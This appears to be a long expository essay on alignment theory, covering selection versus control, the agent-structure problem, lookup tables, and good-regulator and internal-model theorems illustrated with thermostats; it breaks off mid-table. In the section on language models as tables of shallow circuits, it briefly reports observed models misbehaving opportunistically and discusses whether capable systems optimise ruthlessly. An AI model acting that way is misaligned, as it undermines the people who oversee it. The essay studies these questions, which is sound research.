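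The distinction between map and territory can also be unclear because, as several replies point out, a map is a physical object too. If someone sorted 1,000 rocks into a row by weight, finding the right rock for a new reference weight would take about 10 weighings instead of at least 1,000. The row is made of the rocks themselves, but it can be searched like a sorted spreadsheet. Another reply draws on Dennett's observation that a thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tub or the speed of a car. It suggests that even a thermostat searches a map, though one that leaves out nearly everything. This is a loose use of "search", since the simple thermostat never compares its two settings.

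### Optimising systems without a boundary

Both Demski and Wentworth start with something that does the optimising and ask how it works. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, removes this starting point. He considers a whole physical system, including whatever is optimising and whatever it acts on. The system is an optimising system if three things are true:

- It tends to move towards a small set of configurations, called the target set.
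- It does so from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction.
- It continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Some values don't work, although Flint says that any number the computer can store will. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and an estimate of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. The program still fits his definition, but its basin of attraction is smaller than he claims.

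Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit if something knocks it out of the old one. A bottle cap also doesn't qualify. The target set would be the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, but the system reaches the target only from those same arrangements, because water that has escaped doesn't return.

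We can apply the definition to the thermostat without deciding whether the heater belongs to it. A configuration pairs the room's temperature with the stored reading, so there are nine. From any of them, the system reaches a cycle between (1, 1) and (2, 2) within two steps. The basin therefore contains all nine configurations, and the target set contains the two in the cycle. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 0, the system returns to the cycle.

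However, a heater stuck at "on" does even better by this count. From all nine configurations, the room ends up at 2 with a stored reading of 2, so the target set contains just one configuration. Flint would probably accept this, since he also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimising system. He says that there are more optimising systems than agents. His definition explains why a rock on a hillside can look a little like an agent, but it doesn't specify what an agent has that the rock lacks.

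Flint offers three ways to compare optimising systems. Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can overcome. A ball in a valley with a robot built to move it to the bottom is more robust than a ball alone, because the robot can lift it over a barrier. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is acted on. The robot and the ball divide easily, while a tree growing to its full size doesn't divide at all. Retargetability is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball uphill, but no tiny change could make the ball roll uphill by itself. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

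This gives a different answer to the puzzle about the liver. A person, their liver and the economy form an optimising system in which the person's bank balance tends to rise. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part is the optimiser, like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This answer is persuasive for trees and livers but less helpful for the robot and the ball, where an observer can use Flint's own notion of duality to identify the robot as the part that optimises.

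His definition also replaces Yudkowsky's baseline with disturbances. These are still counterfactuals, because the definition concerns what would happen if something moved the ball. But an experimenter can move it and watch, without deciding how likely each outcome would be in a world without optimisation. The observer still has to decide how small the target set must be. One critic asks whether a target set with only one configuration fewer than the basin would count. Another points out that some programs find the lowest point of a function by solving an equation in a single step, so there is no gradual approach to disturb.

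### Searches inside controllers

Flint's definition doesn't depend on how a system reaches its target, but Demski notes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. A chess program contains such a search, and the planning thermostat contains a tiny one.

Controllers can also be the result of a search. An engineer may train a robot's neural network in a physics simulation, where testing many versions takes few resources, and evolution has tested many plants in the real world. The simple thermostat never searches, but its designers may have rejected several rules before choosing the one it uses.

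A search can itself involve a control problem. For example, an oil company looking for the best place for a well is doing selection, because only the final site matters to production. But each test hole costs money that the company can't recover, so deciding where to drill next is a control problem. The company might solve it by searching a model of the rock. Some algorithms similarly build a model of where good options are likely to be and use it to choose which to test. According to Demski, planning several tests ahead is usually not worth the computing time unless each test uses a lot of resources.

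In a reply to Demski, someone who works with control systems objects that he makes control sound like a last resort for when search takes too many resources. If a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm. On this view, engineers search when they don't yet understand the problem well enough to calculate the answer. Demski agrees about the hot tub but points to chess, where search is extremely useful even though the rules are completely known and nothing is hidden, because nobody has a formula for the best move.

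*On Goal-Models* (2026) applies these ideas to people. A student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so they first have to select a plan. A chief executive can instead keep the company on course through constant small corrections. This suggests that selection is an outer loop with control inside it. But the post also proposes that people select plans that maintain their image of themselves, which would make the outermost loop a control process.

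A reply questions the first step because the student will have only one career, so choosing it in advance is still control by Demski's description. A dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best is much closer to selection. The reply proposes that the real difference is how large a gap a world model has to bridge between the evaluation and the final result. The dancer's model only has to predict a competition judge's taste from the coach's, while the student's has to predict decades ahead. This refinement is useful because it makes the contrast between f and t a matter of degree.

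The claim about the outermost loop can also be challenged. *Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes behaviour that a system guides by prediction from behaviour that some process has selected because of its results, and holds that every predictive optimiser emerged from a selective one. If so, the evolution that produced people with self-images is another selection process outside the student's self-image.

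*On Goal-Models* points out that a rocket locked onto a target only checks whether it is on course and corrects itself if it isn't. It doesn't calculate how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking of every possible outcome, so for a controller like this, the observer has to invent most of the ranking.

Whether a controller contains a search may matter most when its circumstances change. *Risks from Learned Optimization* concentrated on selection, according to a co-author, because a system that searches should still find options that suit its objective when it receives a very different input, whereas a controller without a search seems more likely to stop working. The two thermostats fit this pattern, since the planner recovers from a change of wiring once someone corrects its model. But the co-author has little confidence in the argument and admits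 that some controllers might handle a very wide range of inputs without searching.

Demski thinks that a missile-like controller could have a world model and a goal and still act by formula. Demski's co-author expects this to get harder as tasks become more complicated, for example if the missile had to choose its own target and evade countermeasures. Yet AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that play complex video games, did well without any explicit search in their design. They may have learned to search internally, but we can't tell from their play alone.

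## Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture

In 2019, Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers call the agent-structure problem. If it does, someone could infer something about a system's internal parts just from watching its behaviour, whereas the obvious way to find out whether AlphaStar learned to search, for example, is to examine the trained network. *Agent-Structure Problem*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, adds that agent-like architecture usually involves some search procedure.

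Garrabrant says his question is not well specified, because he doesn't know what "agent-like behaviour" or "agent-like architecture" should mean. A better question might be whether anyone can define the two terms so that the claim "agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture" is true, useful and in the spirit of the original. He mostly expects the answer to be no, but thinks the attempt could clarify both terms.

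A proof that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like architecture is useful only if it describes the behaviour and the architecture independently. If we defined agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the claim would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

### Tables, trained policies and ants

Garrabrant doesn't accept a look-up table that copies an agent as a direct counterexample to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, because something has to fill in the table. If someone filled in the 59,049 rows of the thermostat's table by tossing a coin for each, the chance of matching the planning thermostat in every row would be 1 in 2⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹. The only practical way to produce a table that behaves like a sophisticated agent may be to search for it using an agent-like architecture.

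A short program could instead print every possible table, including the good ones. But someone still has to pick out a good table from the rest, and specifying one of 2⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹ tables takes 59,049 bits, which is as much information as the table's own entries contain. Garrabrant therefore widens the conjecture. If a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of three places:

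- the program itself;
- the program's causal history;
- the process that brought the program to our attention.

He compares this to the claim that correlation does imply causation. Ice cream sales are correlated with sunburn because sunny weather causes both, even though ice cream sales don't cause sunburn.

The wider conjecture also covers trained policies. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. If training then stops, the program always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it works as a look-up table. The architecture that compared results and revised the estimates was part of the training process that produced the table, and Kenton and colleagues also locate the agent in that process.

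An ant colony is a harder case because it behaves somewhat like an agent but has no obvious agent-like architecture, and evolution, which produced it, doesn't seem to be an agent either. One reply is that evolution is a weak agent. Whether this works depends on the definition of architecture. If an agent needs a model that predicts the results of its options, evolution doesn't qualify, because it tests organisms in the world rather than predicting how they will do. If generating options and keeping the successful ones is enough, evolution qualifies and the colony is no longer a counterexample.

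One could weaken the conjecture further to require only some "interesting physical structure" in the system's history. Every physical object has a physical history, so this version would have very little content until someone defines "interesting".

### Candidate definitions of the architecture

Garrabrant suggests that an agent-like architecture has a world model and a goal, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He adds that many of these words need further definition, and that "search" might be hard to define generally enough.

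A looser proposal counts behaviour as agent-like if it is more likely than chance to produce a consequence someone could have specified in advance. A bacterium swimming towards food qualifies, but a star doesn't, because we would name "shining" as its target only after seeing what stars do. Under this proposal, a system needs information about its surroundings, information about what its actions do, some way to use both in choosing actions, and a tendency to carry out the actions it chooses. A simple thermostat meets these conditions because its designers built the necessary information into its rule. This makes the implication from agent-like behaviour to agent-like architecture nearly trivial, and the architecture doesn't need a separate world model or search.

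Some features of an architecture do follow from behaviour. Suppose a program reads a number and has to bring it to zero using two buttons, one that raises it by one and one that lowers it by one. In some trials, the buttons are swapped. A fixed rule that depends only on the current number can't succeed in both versions, because at 5 it has to press the left button in one version and the right button in the other. A program that always succeeds must therefore keep some record of what the buttons did. But once the record shows which button is which, a simple rule is enough, so the program's success is evidence of memory and not of planning.

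### The difficulty from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, is about properties of what a program computes, not how it computes it. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Rice's theorem creates a problem for an exact match between behaviour and architecture. If programs had agent-like architecture exactly when they behaved like agents, an algorithm that could recognise that architecture from a program's code could also decide which programs behaved like agents. The theorem rules out such an algorithm.

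A one-way implication can still hold. For example, every program that prints something contains a print instruction, and an algorithm can check for the instruction even though it can't always tell whether the program will ever reach it. It is harder to find a condition of this kind that is informative about agents. Garrabrant thinks a version of his conjecture might hold if it is probabilistic and refers to a program's whole causal history.

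### The selection theorem programme

A reason to expect a connection is that most agents come from processes that favour good performance, such as natural selection, machine learning and economic competition. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposes looking for theorems about what kinds of agent such processes will favour across a broad class of environments. He wants these theorems to answer three questions about an agent:

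- Representation: what are its main components, and what mathematical objects can represent them?
- Interfaces: what passes between the components, and between the agent and its environment?
- Embedding: how do the components relate to the physical system that implements them?

Coherence theorems show that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The utility function and probability distribution that represent the strategy both take the outcomes of bets as inputs. The theorems only weakly address the question about embedding, because they show that the agent acts as if it had a utility function, but not that anything inside it corresponds to one.

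Wentworth expects most selection theorems to cover only one aspect of agents. For instance, an agent with internal state may have several utility functions, and an undominated strategy then only has to ensure that none of them can be improved without making another worse. He also suggests looking for theorems that explain patterns in biology. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains.

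A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* finds the programme very promising, but objects that the coherence theorems assume a kind of agent that may not resemble real agents. This is a serious problem for Garrabrant's question, because a theorem that assumes its subject is an agent can't show that good performance produces agents.

### Steering distant parts of the world

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes the theorem he would most like to see. Under this theorem, a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states would very probably contain a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimises more strongly. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 to anyone who proved such a theorem before Wentworth did.

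Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that can take in any of a fairly broad range of problems and return a solution. It need not try every action in turn. Only the problem and the solution pass between this part and the rest of the system, so together they form a Markov blanket around it. The world model also has to be a distinct part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Occasional random interference, such as a cosmic ray altering a brain's world model, doesn't matter because it carries in no useful information from outside.

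The planning thermostat has a small version of this design. Its planner takes a desired temperature range and returns a heater setting, so someone could change the range without rebuilding the planner. The simple thermostat has no such planner.

In a reply to Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis explains why one might expect the theorem to hold. To control something far away, a system has to anticipate whatever else might affect that thing. If the disturbances can be new and arbitrarily complicated, no fixed list of responses will be enough. An ordinary thermostat doesn't face this problem, but it would if a hostile civilisation were trying to cool the room.

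Other commenters propose counterexamples. Shmi points out that a black hole steers distant matter into a small set of states without any world model. Alex Flint, whose definition of optimising systems also covers things without planners, suggests several more, including a pathogen that makes a whole population cough and a computer programmed to take over other computers with a newly discovered exploit.

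Adam Jermyn replies that the pathogen and the computer aren't robust, since people can develop immunity and programmers can fix the flaw. Another reply is that a computer is very unlikely to contain such an exploit unless we include its programmer in the system. This is less convincing because, as Flint notes, a random collection of atoms is even less likely to form a programmer.

Flint also has a more direct objection to the requirement for separate parts. Suppose an agent first works out how the world is and then improves a plan by small steps. We could replace it with a program that repeatedly does the following:

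1. Generate several possible world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that score better.

Flint argues that this program should eventually reach the same plan, though it generally needs more computation. It never stores an overall world model, so someone inspecting its memory wouldn't find one. The program still generates and scores models, so it does not plan without modelling. But the example suggests that good performance alone can't guarantee the clean separation of modelling from planning that Wentworth describes. Flint thinks it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such a program must have this separation.

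### Altair's formal version

In 2024, Alex Altair set out the mathematical form that a theorem might take in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, after working on the problem with a team of six. He uses the word "policy" for any system that might or might not be an agent, including its internal workings. His framework has these parts:

- a class of environments, which share the same possible states but respond differently to actions;
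- a class of policies, which includes tables, planners and anything in between;
- a running time T, the number of steps for which each policy interacts with each environment;
- a measure of performance across all the environments;
- a limit L on the length of a policy's description;
- a degree of agent structure, a(π), which is 1 for an ideal agent π and perhaps 0 for a table.

The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy could always get out by following the left-hand wall, which takes no planning.

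The next step is to discard every policy that is too long or performs too badly. Altair measures performance by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the ideal result. An absolute standard that kept rising would eventually rule out every policy, because only finitely many results are possible in a given time. The length limit must also be high enough to allow at least one ideal agent, since very short programs can't do much.

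The hoped-for theorem would provide a function f such that every remaining policy π satisfies

a(π) ≥ f(L, T, r),

where r is the largest regret allowed. Given a system's size, how long it ran and how well it did, we could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. If f were always 0, this would be true but useless. The hope is that f approaches 1 as T increases without limit, r falls to 0 and L falls towards the length of an ideal agent.

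Altair acknowledges that this may fail. Some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure, or the result might depend on the order in which the three quantities approach their limits. Most of his terms have a mathematical type but no definition yet. The most important missing definition is that of a(π), since the theorem is supposed to be about agent structure and nobody knows how to measure it.

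The performance measure is also undefined. Expected utility is the most natural choice, but it requires a probability for each environment, and infinitely many environments can't all be equally likely. Altair would probably give simpler environments more weight. A policy can score well on a utility function without maximising utility internally, so scoring policies this way doesn't assume the conclusion.

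### Why the length limit matters

Suppose a policy receives one of two possible observations at each of 20 steps. A table needs a row for every sequence it might have seen so far, which makes

2 + 2² + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 rows.

A table for 21 steps has 4,194,302 rows, and one for 22 steps has 8,388,606. If there are two actions and each row takes only one bit, a limit of 8 million bits allows the first table but not the second. A planner's program can stay the same length however long it runs. If the number of steps T grows while the length limit L stays fixed, the tables therefore become too long, but if L grows while T stays fixed, they fit again. This is one reason the order of the limits could matter.

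*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) applies the same idea to a single program of known length. It defines a look-up table as a program that stores a representation of each input and output and searches through them. Suppose we test a program on 512 inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different. A table would need 1,024 distinct entries, which take at least 10 bits each on average, or 10,240 bits in total. If the program is shorter than that and answers every test correctly, it isn't a table of this kind.

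Harwood calls his result a "very weak" selection theorem. It doesn't show that the program computes the intended function, because the program may go wrong on untested inputs. It also doesn't rule out a program that mixes calculation with lookup, such as one that calculates a number's last digit and then looks up that digit's square in a ten-row table. One commenter objects that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood replies that the difference matters because a calculation may still work on inputs outside the table.

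The length limit also can't exclude simple policies. The simple thermostat has a shorter description than the planning thermostat, so any limit that allows the planning thermostat also allows the simple one. Only the performance requirement can exclude the simple thermostat, and only if its rule fails in some of the environments, such as rooms where "on" cools the air.

### Demanding robustness instead

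Altair also considers excluding tables by testing policies in a larger class of environments. A finite table that performs well in one class may do badly in a larger one because it lacks the necessary rows, whereas an agent may be able to work out what to do. An advantage of this test is that we don't need to know the program's length.

If someone fixes the table first, we can look for an environment in which it fails. But once we fix a finite class of environments and a running time, someone can build a table that copies the best agent in all of them. A robustness condition therefore has to cover environments that the policy's designer couldn't list in advance, or combine a large class of environments with a limit on the policy's length.

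Robustness may not require planning either. In the button example, a program that tests one button and remembers the result can handle any starting number and either arrangement of the buttons without ever comparing two plans.

### What would count as an answer

Wentworth wants an answer about a system's internal parts, so showing that the system behaves as if it had a world model or a goal does not count. He therefore excludes coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem, a result about successful control and models. The answer must also use a framework that could plausibly describe everyday life, brains and neural networks, so he wouldn't accept, for instance, a proof that assumes the environment has no hidden state.

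He would also accept a proof in any one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. He expects people to model agents and environments as arbitrary programs, apply Rice's theorem and declare the problem solved. This wouldn't persuade him because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs, and physical laws give the world a lot of structure that a theorem could use. His model for a convincing disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose argument carries over from one system of arithmetic to any other that is sufficiently expressive.

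This asymmetry is reasonable for a claim that some theorem of this general kind is true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can answer each counterexample with a new condition. When Flint asked whether one physical counterexample would be enough, Wentworth replied that it could be in principle, but that he might instead conclude that the problem description had left something out. Kwa's statement of the problem had already omitted the robustness requirement, which Wentworth had always intended to include. A proof would have the opposite weakness if it defined "robust" or "far away" so strictly that only planners could qualify. In either case, the definitions are more convincing if they are stated before anyone knows which systems they will exclude.

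Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof, because a policy with robustly high performance but no agent structure would show that there is another way to be effective.

Later work has mostly addressed parts of the problem. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that a system with low average regret must have world models and belief-like memory. But a system can have a world model without using it to search.

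### Language models as tables of circuits

In March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* argued that language models might already be a counterexample. In 2019, its author would have predicted that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would optimise ruthlessly for their goals. The models didn't seem to do this, which suggested to the author that they were capable without having an agent's structure.

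The proposed explanation is that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits. Each circuit is shallow, meaning it performs a limited number of steps in sequence, because the model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token. The circuits overlap, so the network can hold far more of them than it has components. Another shallow process picks a circuit that suits the current text, and the output of one circuit can be the input of another.

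Unlike an ordinary look-up table, this collection of circuits doesn't need a row for every possible history, because each circuit can handle many inputs and circuits can combine. A limit on description length might therefore allow it in Altair's framework. The author isn't sure that a network can hold enough circuits for the world's complexity.

The author's evidence comes from watching models work. They often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to form a complicated new plan. When they misbehave, they seem to take an opportunity without carefully hiding what they do or making it part of a larger scheme. These observations are consistent with both a collection of circuits and a poor planner, so they can't determine the architecture. They also concern models from early 2026, and the author mentions the possible reply that more capable systems will behave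 more like optimisers.

Much of the discussion concerns how circuits combine over time. The author thinks that a model struggles to sustain a long search because it has to pass its progress through one token at a time, and each token carries perhaps ten bits. Several commenters point out that a model can also use the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, provided they come from lower layers, so it can carry much more than ten bits from one token to the next.

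Another commenter argues that people also rely on shallow heuristics and have limited short-term memory, but still act as agents. The author suspects that people can hold much more in mind while reasoning, and that they use some form of general-purpose search.

Another reply, which seems to be the most important objection, is that even logic gates can form any program if there are enough of them in the right arrangement. The planning thermostat's chip consists of simple gates, none of which plans, but together they compare two heater settings and pick one. So showing that a model's circuits are shallow doesn't show that the model lacks a search.

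The search could also happen outside the network's individual passes. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each new token can build on everything written so far. The author acknowledges that this allows far more sequential computation but hasn't worked out how it changes the argument. If a model writes down three plans, predicts the result of each and chooses one, the search is partly in the text, so an observer who counts only the network as the agent may miss part of it.

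## What successful regulation implies about internal models

The agent-like architecture that Garrabrant and Wentworth describe includes a world model as well as a search process. The theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves much less than that title claims, though it seems to show that success alone requires a world model. Conant and Ashby claimed that it made model-building compulsory for anyone who designs a regulator and gave the study of the brain a theoretical basis. According to Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite it as proof that good control needs an internal model.

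### The 1970 theorem

Conant and Ashby's set-up has five parts, which they illustrate with a hunter shooting at a pheasant:

- D, the disturbances, such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight;
- S, the state of the system that needs regulating, here the bird and the gun;
- R, the regulator's action, here what happens in the hunter's brain;
- Z, the outcome, which depends on R and S together;
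- G, the set of good outcomes, here the shots that hit.

The obvious test of a regulator is whether Z always falls in G. The proof uses a different test, under which a regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy measures how widely the outcomes vary, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

For example, suppose each day is cold or mild with equal probability, and a heater is on or off. The room's final temperature is 0 on a cold day with the heater off, 2 on a mild day with the heater on, and 1 otherwise. A regulator that heats only on cold days always produces 1, so the entropy of the final temperature is 0. If it instead tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat, the final temperature is 0 a quarter of the time and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

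The proof generalises this comparison. Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could take the action with the likelier outcome slightly more often. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is optimal. All the actions it takes in state s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without affecting Z, which leaves a function from S to R.

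Under Conant and Ashby's theorem, the simplest optimal regulators act as a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that regulators that randomise can be equally successful, but dismiss them as "unnecessarily complex" because the randomness brings no benefit. Thobani replies that a regulator without noise may be harder to build than one with noise.

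The larger problem is that a "model" in this sense need not carry any information about what it models. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes into the hole. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator. The angle counts as a function of the hole's location, because a constant function is still a function, but it carries no information about where the hole is. Minimising entropy also doesn't favour good outcomes over bad ones, so a heater that kept the room at 0 degrees every day would be optimal too. Thobani suggests that Conant and Ashby may have thought that holding the outcome steady was the hard part and that where to hold it was a matter of choice.

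### Storing information before knowing its use

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth points out that the proof also lets the regulator see S directly, so a regulator that just copied S would count as a model of it without inferring anything. He first gives the regulator an observation X that may reveal only part of S, and asks it to maximise expected utility. If two observations lead to the same probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It acts as if it had calculated the posterior P(S | X) and then forgotten X. A table that lists an action for each observation could behave identically, so the result still doesn't show how the regulator works internally.

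Wentworth adds a delay in order to draw a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and then loses access to X. It later receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines what kind of decision it faces, and must act on M and Y alone.

Suppose a heating controller gets one of four readings in the evening, after which the probability of a cold day is 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. In the morning it learns the price of heating and decides whether to heat. An unheated cold day costs the owner £1, so the controller should heat if the probability of a cold day is greater than the price in pounds. If the price is always 40p, the controller only needs to store "heat" or "don't heat". If the price can be 40p or 70p, it should heat at either price after the first two readings, only at 40p after the third, and at neither price after the fourth.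 It now has to store which of the three probabilities applies, but not which of the first two readings it received.

Wentworth's theorem has the same form. Its main condition is that whenever two observations give different posteriors, the best action differs between them for at least one value of Y. An optimal regulator then has to store different summaries for the two observations. If it also stores as little as possible, it stores the same summary whenever the posteriors are the same. The summaries therefore correspond one-to-one with the posteriors.

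The theorem does support a conclusion about internal structure, but that conclusion depends on the limit on storage. Without the limit, the controller could keep the raw reading and look up what to do at each price. The theorem also doesn't specify how the information is encoded, so three coloured lights would count as a "model" for this controller. One commenter took the theorem to support the idea that neural networks trained on complex tasks will build and use models of their environments. That would also require training to produce nearly optimal decisions with little wasted storage, and a version of the theorem that still holds when the decisions and storage are slightly short of optimal.

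Wentworth left open whether his result about single observations holds for entropy as well as utility. A regulator can maximise expected utility by considering each observation separately, but this doesn't work for minimising entropy. If the room always ends at 1 after one observation and always at 2 after another, the outcome has zero entropy in each case but positive entropy overall.

Harwood solves this in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which also allows chance to affect the outcome. Suppose the regulator randomises between two actions after some observation. Let P₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action there, and P₂ the distribution if it always took the second. If it takes the first with probability q, the actual distribution is qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂. Entropy is concave, which means that

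H(qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂) ≥ q·H(P₁) + (1 − q)·H(P₂).

At least one pure choice therefore does as well as the mixture, and it does strictly better if P₁ and P₂ differ. The same reasoning applies to two observations with the same posterior, so the simplest optimal regulator is again a function of P(S | X).

Harwood describes the theorem as a result about behaviour that doesn't reveal a regulator's structure. A commenter objects that it isn't about regulation as engineers understand it, because it doesn't cover a room thermostat, which keeps the temperature steady without modelling anything. Harwood accepts that his set-up is a toy model. He defends looking at entropy by noting that a thermostat could average 25°C with temperatures spread evenly from −25°C to 75°C, and that a better one would narrow the spread.

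### The internal model principle

A related result in control theory does include time. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied regulators that keep working when their parameters change slightly. They proved that such a regulator needs feedback from the variable it regulates, and that the feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the signals the regulator has to follow or cancel.

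Suppose a constant draught cools a room. If a heater's power is proportional to the temperature error, some error has to remain or the heater would switch off. Engineers solve this with an integrator, which adds up past errors and sets the power according to the total. Once the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the heater keeps cancelling the draught, so the total is a very simple model of a constant disturbance.

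If the draught blows only at every other step, a constant total is no longer enough. As long as the heater cancels the draught perfectly, there is no error from which the controller could work out when the next draught is due, so its internal states must alternate in step with the draught.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general version using only sets and functions. The system has an exosystem, which produces the disturbances, a plant, which needs regulating, and a controller. The theorem makes four assumptions:

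- Internal stability: from any start, the system settles into states in which the exosystem's state determines those of the controller and plant.
- Perfect regulation: these settled states all lie in a target set, where the error is zero.
- Error feedback: inside the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Detectability: the sequence of controller states is enough to work out the exosystem's state.

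Once the system has settled, each exosystem state corresponds to one controller state. If two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, error feedback would make the controller's later states identical in both cases, so observing them could not distinguish the two exosystem states. Detectability rules this out. The controller therefore has a different state for each exosystem state, and its states change in the same pattern as the exosystem's, so it contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

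A reader commenting on Harwood's explanation of the theorem, *The internal model principle*, objects that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Harwood largely agrees, and replies that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions. Many controllers do not meet them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that a controller that must keep a noisy system within a margin of error has to keep reacting inside the target set. The simple thermostat also violates error feedback. If it holds a reading of 2, its next reading is 1 when the room is at 2 and 0 when the room is at 1, even though both temperatures are in the desired range. Wonham can derive error feedback instead of assuming it, but only for regulation that stays perfect under a wide range of changes to the exosystem and the plant.

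Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without this assumption, the controller still has a model, but of the whole system, including the controller itself.

Even where the assumptions hold, the copy may not be a model in any useful sense. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets the principle's criteria for a model, because each height of the ground under the wheel gives the spring a different length. Thobani wants a model to make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. In *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), Harwood compares two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each clock's reading tells you the other's, but breaking one has no effect on the other. Harwood wants a world model to change when the world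 does, and to cover bad states as well as good ones, since an agent has to escape the bad ones.

### Regulating sets and beliefs

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what "having a model" means. Under their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently, even if the model is not a copy. These beliefs are like those in the Bayesian interpretation maps described earlier, except that each is a set of possible environment states without probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues show that control theory's internal models are a special case in which observations don't affect how the beliefs change.

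Virgo and colleagues define the good set G as a set of pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's. The goal can therefore concern a room's temperature, the agent's own body temperature or both. A regulating set V is a set of pairs with three properties:

- it is non-empty;
- the coupled system never leaves it after starting inside it;
- it lies entirely inside G.

An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. The observer then chooses one and attributes to each agent state x the belief

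ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in V}.

To check that these beliefs are consistent, imagine someone who knows that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action a and receives observation s. The new state must be in

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B}.

The belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and observation s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The new belief has to include every state that the reasoning allows. It may include more, because Virgo and colleagues let the imagined reasoner forget things.

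Their main lemma is that ψ is consistent, with the environment itself as the model, exactly when the system never leaves V. The proof mostly restates the second condition in terms of beliefs. Never leaving V means that if (x, y) is in V, so is the next pair. Equivalently, if y is possible according to ψ(x), the next environment state is possible according to the next belief, which is the consistency condition.

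The observer also attributes to each agent state x the norm φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}, the set of environment states that would satisfy the agent. V lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, meaning that the agent always "believes" its goal is satisfied. By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set V, exactly when the corresponding beliefs are consistent, imply that its goal is satisfied, and are non-empty for at least one agent state.

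### The thermostat's beliefs

For the simple thermostat, each pair has the form (last reading, temperature). The good set contains the six pairs in which the temperature is 1 or 2. The pair (2, 1) leads to (0, 0), which is outside the good set. The pair (2, 2) leads to (1, 1), and the other four lead to (2, 2).

The smallest regulating set is therefore {(1, 1), (2, 2)}, and the largest is {(0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2)}. The two sets give different beliefs about the temperature.

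| Last reading | Belief from the smallest set | Belief from the largest set |
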